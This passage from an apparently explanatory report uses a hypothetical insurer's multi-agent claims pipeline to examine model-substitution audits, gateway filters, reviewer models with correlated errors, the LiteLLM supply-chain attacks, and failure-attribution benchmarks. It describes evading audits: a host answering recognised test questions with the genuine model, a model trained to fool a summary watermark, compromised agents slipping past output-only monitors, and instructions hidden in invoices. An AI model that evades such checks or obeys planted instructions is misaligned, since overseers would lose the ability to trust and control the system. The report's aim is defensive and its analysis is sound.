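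Collecting more samples makes false accusations more common. When Lu and colleagues compared honest services against the default setting alone, the rate of false accusations rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as they quadrupled the number of tasks. The 25,000 replies that the insurer needs to detect 10% substitution could easily be enough to detect a harmless system prompt too.

Their method, CertClaim, compares the service with every permitted configuration and calculates a p-value for each. It rejects the claim only if the largest p-value is 0.05 or lower. Suppose the insurer lets H use vendor B's weights at either of two temperatures or in an official 8-bit copy. If the p-values are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30, H passes because the third configuration could explain the replies. If the third p-value is 0.03 instead, H fails because none of the configurations fits.

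CertClaim requires a single permitted configuration to fit all the evidence, which includes how the agent works through coding tasks, how many calls it makes, and its answers to separate test questions. If a 4-bit model's workflow fits only one permitted configuration and its answers fit only another, the combined evidence rules out both.

The tests covered 44 models, eight of which served as the claimed model, in 18 combinations of model, agent software and tasks. CertClaim's rate of false accusations was statistically compatible with the 5% limit in all 18. Its average AUC was 0.992, while none of the six older methods averaged above 0.77. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 97% of substitutes. It was worse at detecting models that blended the genuine model's weights with those of a closely related model, with an AUC of 0.877.

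In this comparison, AgentProv exceeded the 5% false-alarm limit in all 18 combinations. It wrongly flagged 20% of honest services even in their default configuration, far more than in its own paper. Lu and colleagues rebuilt AgentProv from its description and tested it on coding services, varying the temperature and reasoning mode as well as the system prompt. The two sets of results are therefore not directly comparable, but the low false-alarm rate in AgentProv's paper clearly shouldn't be assumed to hold in other settings.

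Using one batch of tasks, CertClaim caught between 70.8% and 100% of services that sent about a quarter of their traffic to a substitute. But if a host recognised half of the separate test questions and answered them with the genuine model, detection of the 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B fell to 15%. A longer list of permitted configurations also makes a substitute harder to detect, so the insurer should permit only those that H has a reason to use. The insurer would also have to build its own version for invoices, because CertClaim's tasks are for coding agents.

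### Evidence that needs the vendor's or host's help

Zhang and colleagues use the reasoning summaries that some services return. With the vendor's agreement, an auditor chooses a secret set of tokens for each model, about 30% of its vocabulary, and trains a small add-on that makes the model favour those tokens when it writes summaries. Later, the auditor counts the secret tokens in a summary and compares the count C with the average μ and standard deviation σ for genuine summaries of that length:

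Z = (C − μ) ÷ σ

If 200-token summaries from the named model contained 120 secret tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 8, a summary with 64 would score −7, and the auditor would have good reason to doubt that the named model wrote it.

In tests on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, the method caught between 97.5% and 100% of substitutions on average, depending on the subject, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. When the researchers translated summaries into another language and back, the average detection rate for mathematics fell to 79%. A model trained to imitate genuine summaries fooled the auditor up to 62.9% of the time.

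The bigger problem is that the summary may not come from the model that did the work. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers only the summary. Vendor A could use the named model to write the planner's summary and another model to write the payment call. Anthropic uses a separate model to write summaries, so the mark would identify that model unless Anthropic changed this.

Attested hardware provides stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that the machine's owner can't secretly alter. It issues a signed statement containing a hash of the software and weights it has loaded, and the customer compares that hash with the expected one. This would work well for host H, because anyone can calculate the hash of vendor B's published weights. For vendor A's secret weights, the insurer would need someone it trusts to confirm which model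 the hash belongs to. The insurer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown in 2025 with Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100 processor. With one request at a time, output fell from 117 to 99 tokens per second, about 15%, and the wait for the first token grew by 9%. With 64 requests at once, which is closer to how a busy host works, output fell from 971 to 943 tokens per second, about 3%, and the wait grew by 16%. These figures don't cover a large model spread across many processors.

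With recomputation, the host records a commitment to its work on each request, such as a hash of intermediate results, and a checker with the same weights later reruns a random sample of requests. This avoids the e² problem because the checker can judge each request separately. If H used a substitute model for 10% of requests and every check were conclusive, 30 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one substitution (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96).

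Repeating 1% of requests adds roughly 1% to the computing bill, plus the cost of keeping the records. But different machines running the named model don't produce identical results, so the checker has to allow some tolerance, and a lightly compressed copy of the model might fall within it.

A cryptographic proof of inference would let the insurer check that a particular set of weights produced a reply, without vendor A having to reveal the weights. However, Cai and colleagues describe the overhead for large models as substantial and consider attested hardware more promising.

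| Method | What the host or vendor must do | Cost | Can it cover one past request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD test | Nothing | About 250 replies; under $1 in 2024 | No |
| Rank test | Nothing, if the weights are public | One reply per prompt, plus many local ones | No |
| AgentProv | Nothing | 1,000 queries; under $1 | No |
| CertClaim | Nothing, though an agreed list of settings helps | 4 to 16 batches of tasks for each permitted setting, then the audit | No |
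| Marked summaries | Run the auditor's add-on | Training one add-on per model | The summary only |
| Attested hardware | Run the model on suitable chips and issue signed statements | 3% to 15% less output in a 2025 test | Yes, if the statement is tied to the request |
| Recomputation | Record a commitment for every request | Roughly the share of requests repeated | Yes, if the records survive |
| Cryptographic proof | Produce a proof with the reply | Substantial for large models | Yes |

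For the disputed payment, the insurer would need one of the last three, and would have to have arranged it with H before the claim arrived. Otherwise, it can test H's service today and treat a failure as a reason to ask H for its server logs.

### The right model can still misread an invoice

Even if H had attested hardware, and its signed statement showed that vendor B's exact weights read the invoice, the model could still have returned 42,000. The statement confirms which program and weights were running, but not how often they make mistakes. If training on thousands of invoices with misplaced decimal points had taught vendor B's model to misplace them, the attested copy would do the same.

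Conversely, a 4-bit copy might read amounts as accurately as the original, in which case H would have broken its contract without causing the overpayment. To find out, the insurer could give both versions a few hundred invoices with known amounts and count the errors. The result would be useful whichever model H was running, because the insurer has to decide how thoroughly to check invoice amounts before the planner receives them.

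## Checks placed between components

The insurer can tolerate occasional misread amounts from its invoice reader if it catches them before paying. It could use a passive observer, which receives a copy of the messages and can raise an alarm but can't stop or delay them. It could also use a filter, which sits in a message's path and can block it, or a reviewer model, which examines a draft and may be able to send it back for changes.

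| | Passive observer | Filter | Reviewer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Beside the pipeline, on a copy of the logs or spans | In the path of a message, often at the gateway | Between a draft and the action based on it |
| Input | Many claims together, usually afterwards | One message or tool call at a time | The draft, and any documents the operator adds |
| How it decides | Rules, statistics or a model, which can trigger an alarm | A fixed rule, or a score compared with a threshold | A language model generates an approval, a rejection or a list of changes |
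| If it fails | Payments continue without alarms, and nobody may notice | Messages all pass or all stop, depending on the operator's settings | The harness gets no usable verdict and must retry, hold the claim or go ahead |
| If it is slow | The alarm comes late | Every message waits | The claim waits, and waits again after each revision |

An observer is the best of the three at finding patterns across claims. A payment of 42,000 euros could be correct for an expensive car, but a garage whose last ten payments were all ten times its usual bill would stand out on a chart. An observer that ran every hour would have found the overpayment well before the end of the month, though probably after the payment had gone out.

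Position matters a lot for the other two. In the trace of the disputed claim, vendor D's model approved the draft before the planner generated the payment call. If the planner added the zero in that call, even a perfect reviewer would have missed the error because the draft was correct. A filter between the payment call and the bank could have caught it with a rule rejecting any payment above the invoice total. But if the invoice reader had returned 42,000 as the total, the payment would have matched it and passed.

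When a filter crashes or takes too long, the surrounding software can either let the waiting message through (failing open) or hold it (failing closed). Suppose the insurer settles 2,000 claims a day and the filter is unavailable for 0.5% of them. Failing open would mean ten unchecked payments a day, while failing closed would leave ten claims for staff to review. Holding the payments seems clearly better here, though a filter for rude language in customer chats might reasonably fail open.

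A time limit on human approval raises the same question. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) recommends rejecting any request that nobody answers in time. Otherwise an attacker could submit a risky request on a Friday evening and wait for the system to approve it. The log should also record whether a claim passed a check or was never checked, because otherwise both would appear as a claim with no alarm.

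Delays from these checks add up. The disputed claim involved seven calls to models and agents, so a filter that took 0.2 seconds to examine each request and each reply would have added 2.8 seconds (14 × 0.2) to the 29 seconds the claim took.

Vendor D's reviewer model currently only approves or rejects. If the insurer let it request changes, each round would take about seven seconds, four for the planner's new draft and three for the review. The two models could keep disagreeing, so the harness would need to send the claim to a person after a set number of rounds, perhaps two. A requested change can be wrong, so the insurer should keep every draft.

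### What a gateway cannot block

A gateway is a convenient place for filters because the operator's calls already pass through it. When the planner sends a price-check request, the gateway could remove the policyholder's name or block the request from reaching vendor C. It could also hold the returned opinion until a filter has examined it.

Between those two moments, C's agent may query a parts database or email the garage. C's machines connect to those services directly, so the insurer's gateway never receives the traffic and can't block it. The same is true of a web search that runs on vendor A's servers.

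The returned opinion may look normal. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a guard that checks only final answers can miss a compromised agent whose answers still read well. They note that when agents call one another, there may be no single display that shows the whole chain of tools. Their list of threats is weak evidence of how often this happens, because they drafted it with generative AI before an expert reviewed it. But the network path alone is enough to explain why monitoring can miss a compromised agent.

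The insurer could reduce the problem by supplying some of the tools itself. If C's agent had to use the insurer's price database, those calls would come back through the insurer's gateway. C could still use other tools without the insurer's knowledge. Running C's agent on the insurer's machines, with every outgoing connection forced through the gateway, would be stronger, but C would have to sell the agent in that form. The simplest precaution is to send C only the repair description and the price, since it doesn't need to know whose car it is.

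### Most alarms can be false

A filter with good test results can still produce mostly false alarms if harmful messages are rare. Suppose 1% of messages are harmful, perhaps because a garage has hidden instructions to the planner in an invoice. The filter catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. For 10,000 messages, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
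|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are right, or about 15%. If b is the share of messages that are harmful, c the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags, then:

share of alarms that are right = (b × c) ÷ [b × c + (1 − b) × f]

Catching every harmful message would raise the share of alarms that are right only to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 65%. An operator comparing filters should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate on its own kind of traffic as well as the catch rate. The share also depends on how common harmful messages are. If only one message in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 2% of the original filter's alarms would be right, and staff might soon start clearing alarms without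 reading them.

Pipelines tend to accumulate filters, because each team or vendor may add one where it receives work. Suppose a request has to pass five filters, each of which wrongly flags 5% of harmless requests. If their errors are independent, a harmless request gets through all five with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the filters stop about 23% of harmless requests. In a pipeline that receives 2,000 legitimate claims a day, they would stop about 450.

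In exchange, if the filters' misses were independent, a harmful message would have only a 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, chance of passing all five. But if the five filters were copies of the same model with the same settings, they would probably flag nearly the same messages. Together they would stop only about 5% of harmless requests, but the four extra filters would catch almost no additional harmful messages.

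A simple rule has a much lower false-alarm rate when the facts are clear-cut. The insurer can compare every payment with the invoice total and rarely stop a correct payment. It can't write a similar rule to detect hidden instructions, which is one reason to use a model as a filter or reviewer.

### The case for a reviewer from another vendor

The insurer may have chosen vendor D's reviewer model because vendor A made the planner. It may have expected models trained separately by two companies to make different mistakes, so that D's model would catch most of A's errors. This works only if the two products run different models and those models tend to fail on different cases. The reviewer must also have enough information to notice the error, and it must not favour drafts that resemble its own answers.

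Like vendor C's price checker, D's reviewer may share a base model with A's planner. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Such agreement doesn't prove a common origin, but a customer who found it would have good reason to ask the vendors about it.

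Even models with no known connection often make the same mistakes. Accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often their wrong answers matched. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one from the AI platform Hugging Face.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions per model | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random guessing |
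|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

The expected rates differ because HELM's questions have three wrong options each, while most of Hugging Face's have nine. Random guessing is a weak baseline, since some wrong options are more tempting than others and would mislead people too. For an operator, however, it makes little difference whether two models share an error because of similar training or a misleading question, since neither model catches it.

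Choosing a different vendor reduced the overlap in errors. Kim and colleagues found that, after controlling for accuracy and other features, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. A shared architecture added another 7.6 points on Hugging Face.

But more accurate models were also more likely to give the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On HELM, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will agree on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. An operator who replaced two average models with two very good ones would see fewer errors overall, but a larger share of the remaining errors would match. On Hugging Face, the same difference in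 accuracy raised agreement by only about 5 percentage points, so the value of a second vendor seems to depend on the task.

Kim and colleagues also tried a task closer to office work. Twenty models from five companies rated 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 pairs by hand. They measured how far each model's rating was from the human one and whether different models erred in the same direction. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Some of this correlation may come from errors in the human ratings, because if a person judged a résumé too harshly, every sensible model would seem too generous.

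### Measuring similarity with CAPA

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the overlap differently. They started from error consistency, an older measure of how often two models are both right or both wrong, compared with what their accuracy alone would produce. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would match in this sense on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. Error consistency subtracts the expected share from the observed one and divides by the largest possible excess:

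k = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

This measure counts two different wrong answers as agreement, which would be misleading for the insurer. If one model misreads the invoice as 42,000 euros and another misreads it as 420, comparing their answers reveals the problem at once. It is more dangerous if both misread it as 42,000, because the comparison then shows no discrepancy.

Goel and colleagues' measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), compares the answers themselves and uses the probability that each model assigns to each option. For multiple-choice questions, the formulas are:

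observed = average over all questions of Σ [p₁(o) × p₂(o)]

expected = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

CAPA = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models assign to option o, and the sum covers all the options for a question. The models assign average probabilities a₁ and a₂ to the correct option, and n is the number of options. The last part of the expected value treats independent models as spreading their errors evenly over the wrong options.

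For example, suppose every question has four options and each model gives the correct one a probability of 0.8 on average. The expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 × ⅓ ≈ 0.653. If the observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is 0.097 ÷ 0.347, or about 0.28. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and a negative score means they agree less often. If an API returns no probabilities, the auditor can give the chosen answer a probability of 1 and the others 0, so an operator with black-box access can also use CAPA.

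Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with other developers' models in its group. CAPA, which measures overlap in models' mistakes, was higher among the more accurate models. This trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions explained little of it. The results don't show what caused the overlap, or whether the trend has continued in the models on sale in late 2026.

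The two papers agree, but they aren't completely independent confirmations because both use data from the same Hugging Face leaderboard. Kim and colleagues' HELM and résumé results therefore add more support than their Hugging Face result.

### Reviewers that prefer similar answers

Goel and colleagues also tested whether a model used as a judge favours models like itself. They selected 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, choosing ones that also made sense without the answer options. Each of 39 models answered the questions both with and without the options. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate CAPA, and nine judge models marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

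All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because models similar to a capable judge tend to be accurate too. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65, but they remained statistically significant for every judge.

In one example, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, acting as the judge, marked as correct 71% of answers from a much smaller Qwen2.5 model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and Llama 51%, so the judge greatly overestimated both models' accuracy and ranked them in the wrong order.

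Kim and colleagues' version of the experiment shows how this can happen. They used the judge's own answers as the answer key, so any mistake another model shared with the judge counted as correct. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They also underrated more accurate models, because some of those models' correct answers counted as wrong. If vendor D's model were weaker than the planner, it could both approve shared errors and send back correct drafts. Kim and colleagues recommend using known answers to calibrate each combination of model and judge.

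Vendor D's model can be given an easier job than these judges had. The judges had to rely on what they had learned in training, but an insurer can give its reviewer the invoice. Comparing two amounts on a page requires much less knowledge than marking an exam without the answers, so the overlap in errors might be smaller. Goel and colleagues also say that they found a correlation, not a cause, and that their method still needs to be extended to free text.

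Giving the reviewer the invoice may matter more than which company made the reviewer. If D's model receives only the planner's draft ("invoice total 42,000, pay 42,000"), it has nothing to compare the amount with. A model from a different company would probably approve the draft too. Even a second copy of the planner would have some chance of finding the error if it received the invoice image.

Giving the reviewer the same image still doesn't make the two readings fully independent. If the garage prints the amount as "4200,0" with a faint comma, both models may read 42,000, and that shared error would come from the printout rather than from their training.

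### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose the insurer has two reviewer models, each of which misses 10% of bad drafts. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If the misses tend to fall on the same drafts, the joint miss rate is higher. With p as each reviewer's miss rate and r as the correlation between their misses:

joint miss rate = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The first term is the rate for independent reviewers, and the second adds the overlap. With r = 0.5, the rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

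| Correlation between misses | Bad drafts that both reviewers miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.25 | about 33 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 | 100 |

With r = 0.5, when one reviewer misses an error, the other misses it 55% of the time, even though it misses only 10% of all errors. The insurer would pay for two reviews, but the second would catch less than half of the errors the first missed.

The value of 0.5 is only an illustration. CAPA and the agreement rates in Kim and colleagues' paper measure matching answers, so the insurer can't use either directly as r in the formula. It could instead measure r by giving both reviewers 1,000 drafts with known errors. If each missed the errors in 100 drafts, including 32 that both missed, r would be (0.032 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09, or about 0.24. Some of the drafts should have the awkward printing and missing documents found in real claims, because errors that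 are too obvious would make both reviewers look better than they are.

Correlated errors also weaken a common remedy for false alarms, which is to act only when two filters flag the same message. Suppose two filters like the earlier one check the same 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. If their errors were independent, they would jointly flag 81 harmful messages and about 25 harmless ones, so about 77% of the joint alarms would be right. If the correlation were 0.5 for both misses and false flags, they would jointly flag about 86 harmful messages and 260 harmless ones, and only about 25% of the joint alarms would be right.

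For the insurer, a different kind of check seems better value than a third reviewer model. A rule that compares the payment with the invoice total doesn't have a language model's error patterns. For payments over 10,000 euros, an employee could phone the garage, which would take a few minutes and wouldn't depend on how a person or model read the invoice.

### When the gateway is compromised

Filters at a gateway are only as trustworthy as the gateway, and the insurer probably didn't write that software. A gateway usually holds the operator's keys to several vendors' APIs, which makes it a target for thieves. In Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), researchers at the security company Sonatype explain that attackers who compromise LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, can steal secrets without breaking into the systems those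 secrets protect.

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. The code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys, and sent them to the attackers. Help Net Security attributes the attack to a criminal group called TeamPCP.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms the compromise and reports more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI quarantined the compromised versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says those versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's longer time is more plausible, because LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installations a minute would produce only about 68,000 downloads in 40 minutes.

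The company behind LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it had added as a check when preparing releases. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that months later, in August, the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the attack to 2,488 corporate domains. A domain's presence in the archive doesn't show how much its owner lost.

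PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations automatically fetched the newest version. It advises developers to use a lock file, which fixes the exact version and hash of each package, and to wait a few days before installing new releases. A three-day wait would have kept out both malicious versions. Users of LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made copy of the gateway, were safe in March because the image used fixed versions of its packages.

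Pinning a version and then forgetting about it can also leave flaws in place that are discovered later. After the March attack, LiteLLM recommended version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a newer one. Dholakia and Jaffer's *Security Update* later announced a flaw in the code that checks the gateway's API keys, which could let an attacker insert database commands. The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, so an insurer that had stayed on 1.82.6 to avoid the malware would still have been vulnerable.

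Attackers compromised LiteLLM again on 21 October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when a master key for an internal system appeared in a public code repository. LiteLLM's staff noticed, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it. In October an intruder used the key to obtain login credentials for the owner of the company's GitHub account, which holds its code, and then for two of LiteLLM's engineers.

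LiteLLM's release process had a check against a single compromised account. Normally an engineer started a release and a special account, tied to a physical device in the office, approved it. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to speed up releases, so a second engineer could approve instead. The intruder started the malicious release with one engineer's credentials and approved it with another's, so the log showed two people. Jensen and Wang point out that the intruder could also have removed the rule with the owner's credentials.

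*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Microsoft's security researchers, describes how the release stole credentials and loaded code from elsewhere. This time the public container images were affected too. For more than two and a half hours, anyone who requested the image labelled "latest" received the malicious version. Customers who used LiteLLM's private registry were not affected.

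The thieves began testing stolen cloud credentials about four and a half hours after collecting them, according to Help Net Security. An insurer that had installed the October release would therefore need to replace its keys for vendors A, C and D and for host H the same day. It should also compare the gateway's logs with the vendors' logs, because malware that can download and run new code could also change the gateway's logs.

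## Finding the component that caused a failure

Suppose the insurer's logs are intact and include the amounts. They show that host H returned 42,000 for an invoice of 4,200, and that vendor D's reviewer model approved a draft with the wrong figure even though the insurer had sent the model the invoice image. The insurer wants to know which component's mistake caused the overpayment.

Failure attribution means identifying the component and the step that caused a pipeline to fail. Finding an error in the log is not enough, because many errors don't affect the result. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites a study of 150 traces in which verification failures also appeared frequently in successful runs. If D's model approves careless drafts every day, finding one such approval in a failed claim is only weak evidence that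 it caused the failure.

### Two definitions of the cause

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the cause by what would have happened without it. Take a failed run and replace one mistaken action with a correct one. The steps before it stay the same, and the later steps adjust. If the run now succeeds, the mistake was a decisive error. With Z = 1 for a failed run and Z = 0 for a successful one, agent i's mistake at step t is decisive if:

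Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with that mistake corrected) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts as the cause. At the insurer, two mistakes meet it. A correct reading of the invoice would have led to a payment of 4,200 euros, and a rejection by the reviewer model would have stopped the incorrect payment. The invoice reader acted first, so it counts as the cause.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the cause as the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. If a later component was responsible for catching an early mistake and could still have done so, the cause is the step at which that component missed it, not the mistake itself. Vendor D's model was responsible for comparing the draft with the invoice, so by this definition its approval caused the failure.

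| What happened | Earliest error whose correction would have brought success | Earliest step at which failure was inevitable |
|---|---|---|
| The reader returned 42,000; the reviewer had the invoice and approved | Invoice reader | Reviewer model |
| The reader returned 42,000; the reviewer received only the draft | Invoice reader | Invoice reader |
| The reader returned 4,200; the planner added a zero after the review | Planner | Planner |

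The answers in the right-hand column differ for the same misreading because the insurer sent the reviewer different documents. Anyone using Chen and colleagues' definition therefore needs a record of what each component was supposed to check and what it received. Under their formal version, failure is inevitable only when every feasible continuation fails. Read literally, that would clear the reviewer too, because the planner could still have generated the right amount by luck in the payment call.

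Some failures have no single decisive error. If the reader had misread the amount and the planner had also used another policyholder's bank details, the payment would still have been wrong after correcting either mistake alone. For such cases, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, choose the mistake whose correction would reduce the failure most. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) rejects limiting each failure to a single label. Its benchmark allows several attributions for one failure and records the annotators' reasons for each. That seems closer to what an insurer needs, since the insurer can repair both components.

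### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues also built Who&When, a set of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. One of the systems, Magentic-One, is a hand-built team of five agents and accounts for 58 of the failures. A program called CaptainAgent assembled the other systems for particular tasks. The tasks are questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning.

Three experts read the logs and named the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason. This took about 84 hours, or roughly 27 minutes per failure. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels, and they settled those cases by discussion. Nobody reran the systems with corrections, so the labels are expert judgements about what a correction would have changed.

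The researchers then asked GPT-4o to do the same job in three ways. In the all-at-once method, the model receives the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it receives one step at a time and stops at the first one it judges mistaken. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the error and repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left, which takes three decisions for a log of eight steps.

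These are the averages over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the question supplied.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

No single method achieved both of the accuracies that the paper's abstract reports for "the best method", 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for finding the decisive step. The all-at-once method was best at naming the agent but worse than chance at finding the step. All three methods got worse as logs grew longer, and they found almost no decisive steps in the longest Magentic-One logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

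Accuracy at naming the responsible agent can overstate how well a model locates a failure. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.77% of the Magentic-One failures but the right step in only 6.90%, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong step. Four of the nine spans in the insurer's trace belong to vendor A's planner, so blaming "the planner" wouldn't tell the insurer whether to change the instructions for the draft or the format of the payment call.

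The methods were more accurate in aggregate than on individual failures. Across the Magentic-One failures, all three correctly identified the agent that made the largest number of decisive errors. An insurer could therefore use such a method more confidently to learn which component fails most often over a year than to settle a single claim.

### What fuller traces add

The Who&When logs contain each agent's output but not its input. Chen and colleagues estimate that, using such logs, developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures. An agent that gives a wrong figure may have misread a correct source or copied a wrong one, and its output looks the same in both cases.

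The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failed runs, taken from 380 runs of three agent systems. Software placed between each system and its language model copied every request and reply, much as a gateway does. The traces include each step's full input, its output and any tool records, as well as each agent's instructions and tools and the whole system's code. Three annotators labelled the component and step that caused each failure. Agreement between their first independent labels was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

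The best method that only read the traces let GPT-4o browse them as an engineer might, opening individual steps when it needed them.

| What the model could read | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without instructions, tools and system code | 57% | 23% |
| Without the inputs to each step | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Full traces raised accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure by about three quarters, mostly because they included the inputs. The model also had the correct answer to each task, or the test results for programming tasks. Without these, the full-trace figures fell to 59.1% and 26.1%.

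Position in the run also mattered. In Magentic-One, the model found 52% of the decisive steps that fell in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. A bad early decision may not produce a visible problem until many steps later. The disputed claim has only nine spans, but the misread amount entered at span 3 and caused no visible problem until the money had gone.

If the insurer has recorded the content of its calls, it has most of the inputs to vendor A's, vendor D's and host H's models, but not any instructions those companies add. For vendor C's agent, it has only one question and one opinion, which is close to the outputs-only case.

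### Results from autumn 2026

Newer methods try to follow an error through the log instead of judging each step separately. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) starts at the visible failure and traces back through the information it relied on. A model marks where an error enters, is passed on or disappears, and also looks for loops in which agents repeat the same fruitless action. This produces at most four possible causes. The model then judges which correction would have made the run succeed, but nobody applies the correction to test that judgement.

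Wang and colleagues' DCFA builds a graph of which steps depended on which, picks a suspect step, and then examines its neighbours. For each step, it estimates how much closer the run would have come to the correct answer if that step had been right. A language model simulates these corrections too.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks, at each important hand-off, whether the receiving agent used its source faithfully, introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. In one of the paper's cases, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake went into the final answer. At the insurer, this check would distinguish a planner that received 42,000 and copied it from one that received 4200.0 and dropped the decimal point.

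| Method | Failures tested | Correct answer supplied? | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | 58 from Magentic-One | No | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | 126 from automatically built systems | No | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 58 from Magentic-One | Yes | Not reported | 24.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | 126 from automatically built systems | Yes | Not reported | 53.2% |

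BLADE's results aren't directly comparable with these. Guo and colleagues tested it on 1,228 failures in five groups, some from Who&When and some from a newer benchmark in which researchers planted the errors. They also used a different model, Jev, which returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers. With Jev and no correct answers supplied, BLADE found the right step more often than the all-at-once method in every group, by 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points.

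Wang and colleagues' two figures come from different models, GPT-5 for Magentic-One and DeepSeek-R1 for the other systems. Averaged over the six models they tried, the results were 20.7% and 44.8%. Supplying the correct answer makes the task easier. This is realistic for the disputed claim, because the insurer can read 4,200 on the invoice, but it wouldn't be for a dispute about whether vendor C's price opinion was sensible.

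Papers also score methods differently. *DeFA* (2026) pools the two parts of Who&When and also reports how often a method comes within one or three steps of the correct step. Pooling alone would turn Liao and colleagues' 32.8% and 50.0% into 44.6%, since more than two thirds of the failures come from the automatically built systems, whose logs are short.

Methods have improved since 2025, especially on short logs. One that names the right agent in 74% of cases is good enough for deciding where an engineer should look first. It would be a poor basis for withholding payment from host H, because the insurer can't tell from the label alone whether it is correct.

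### Why other companies' components make it harder

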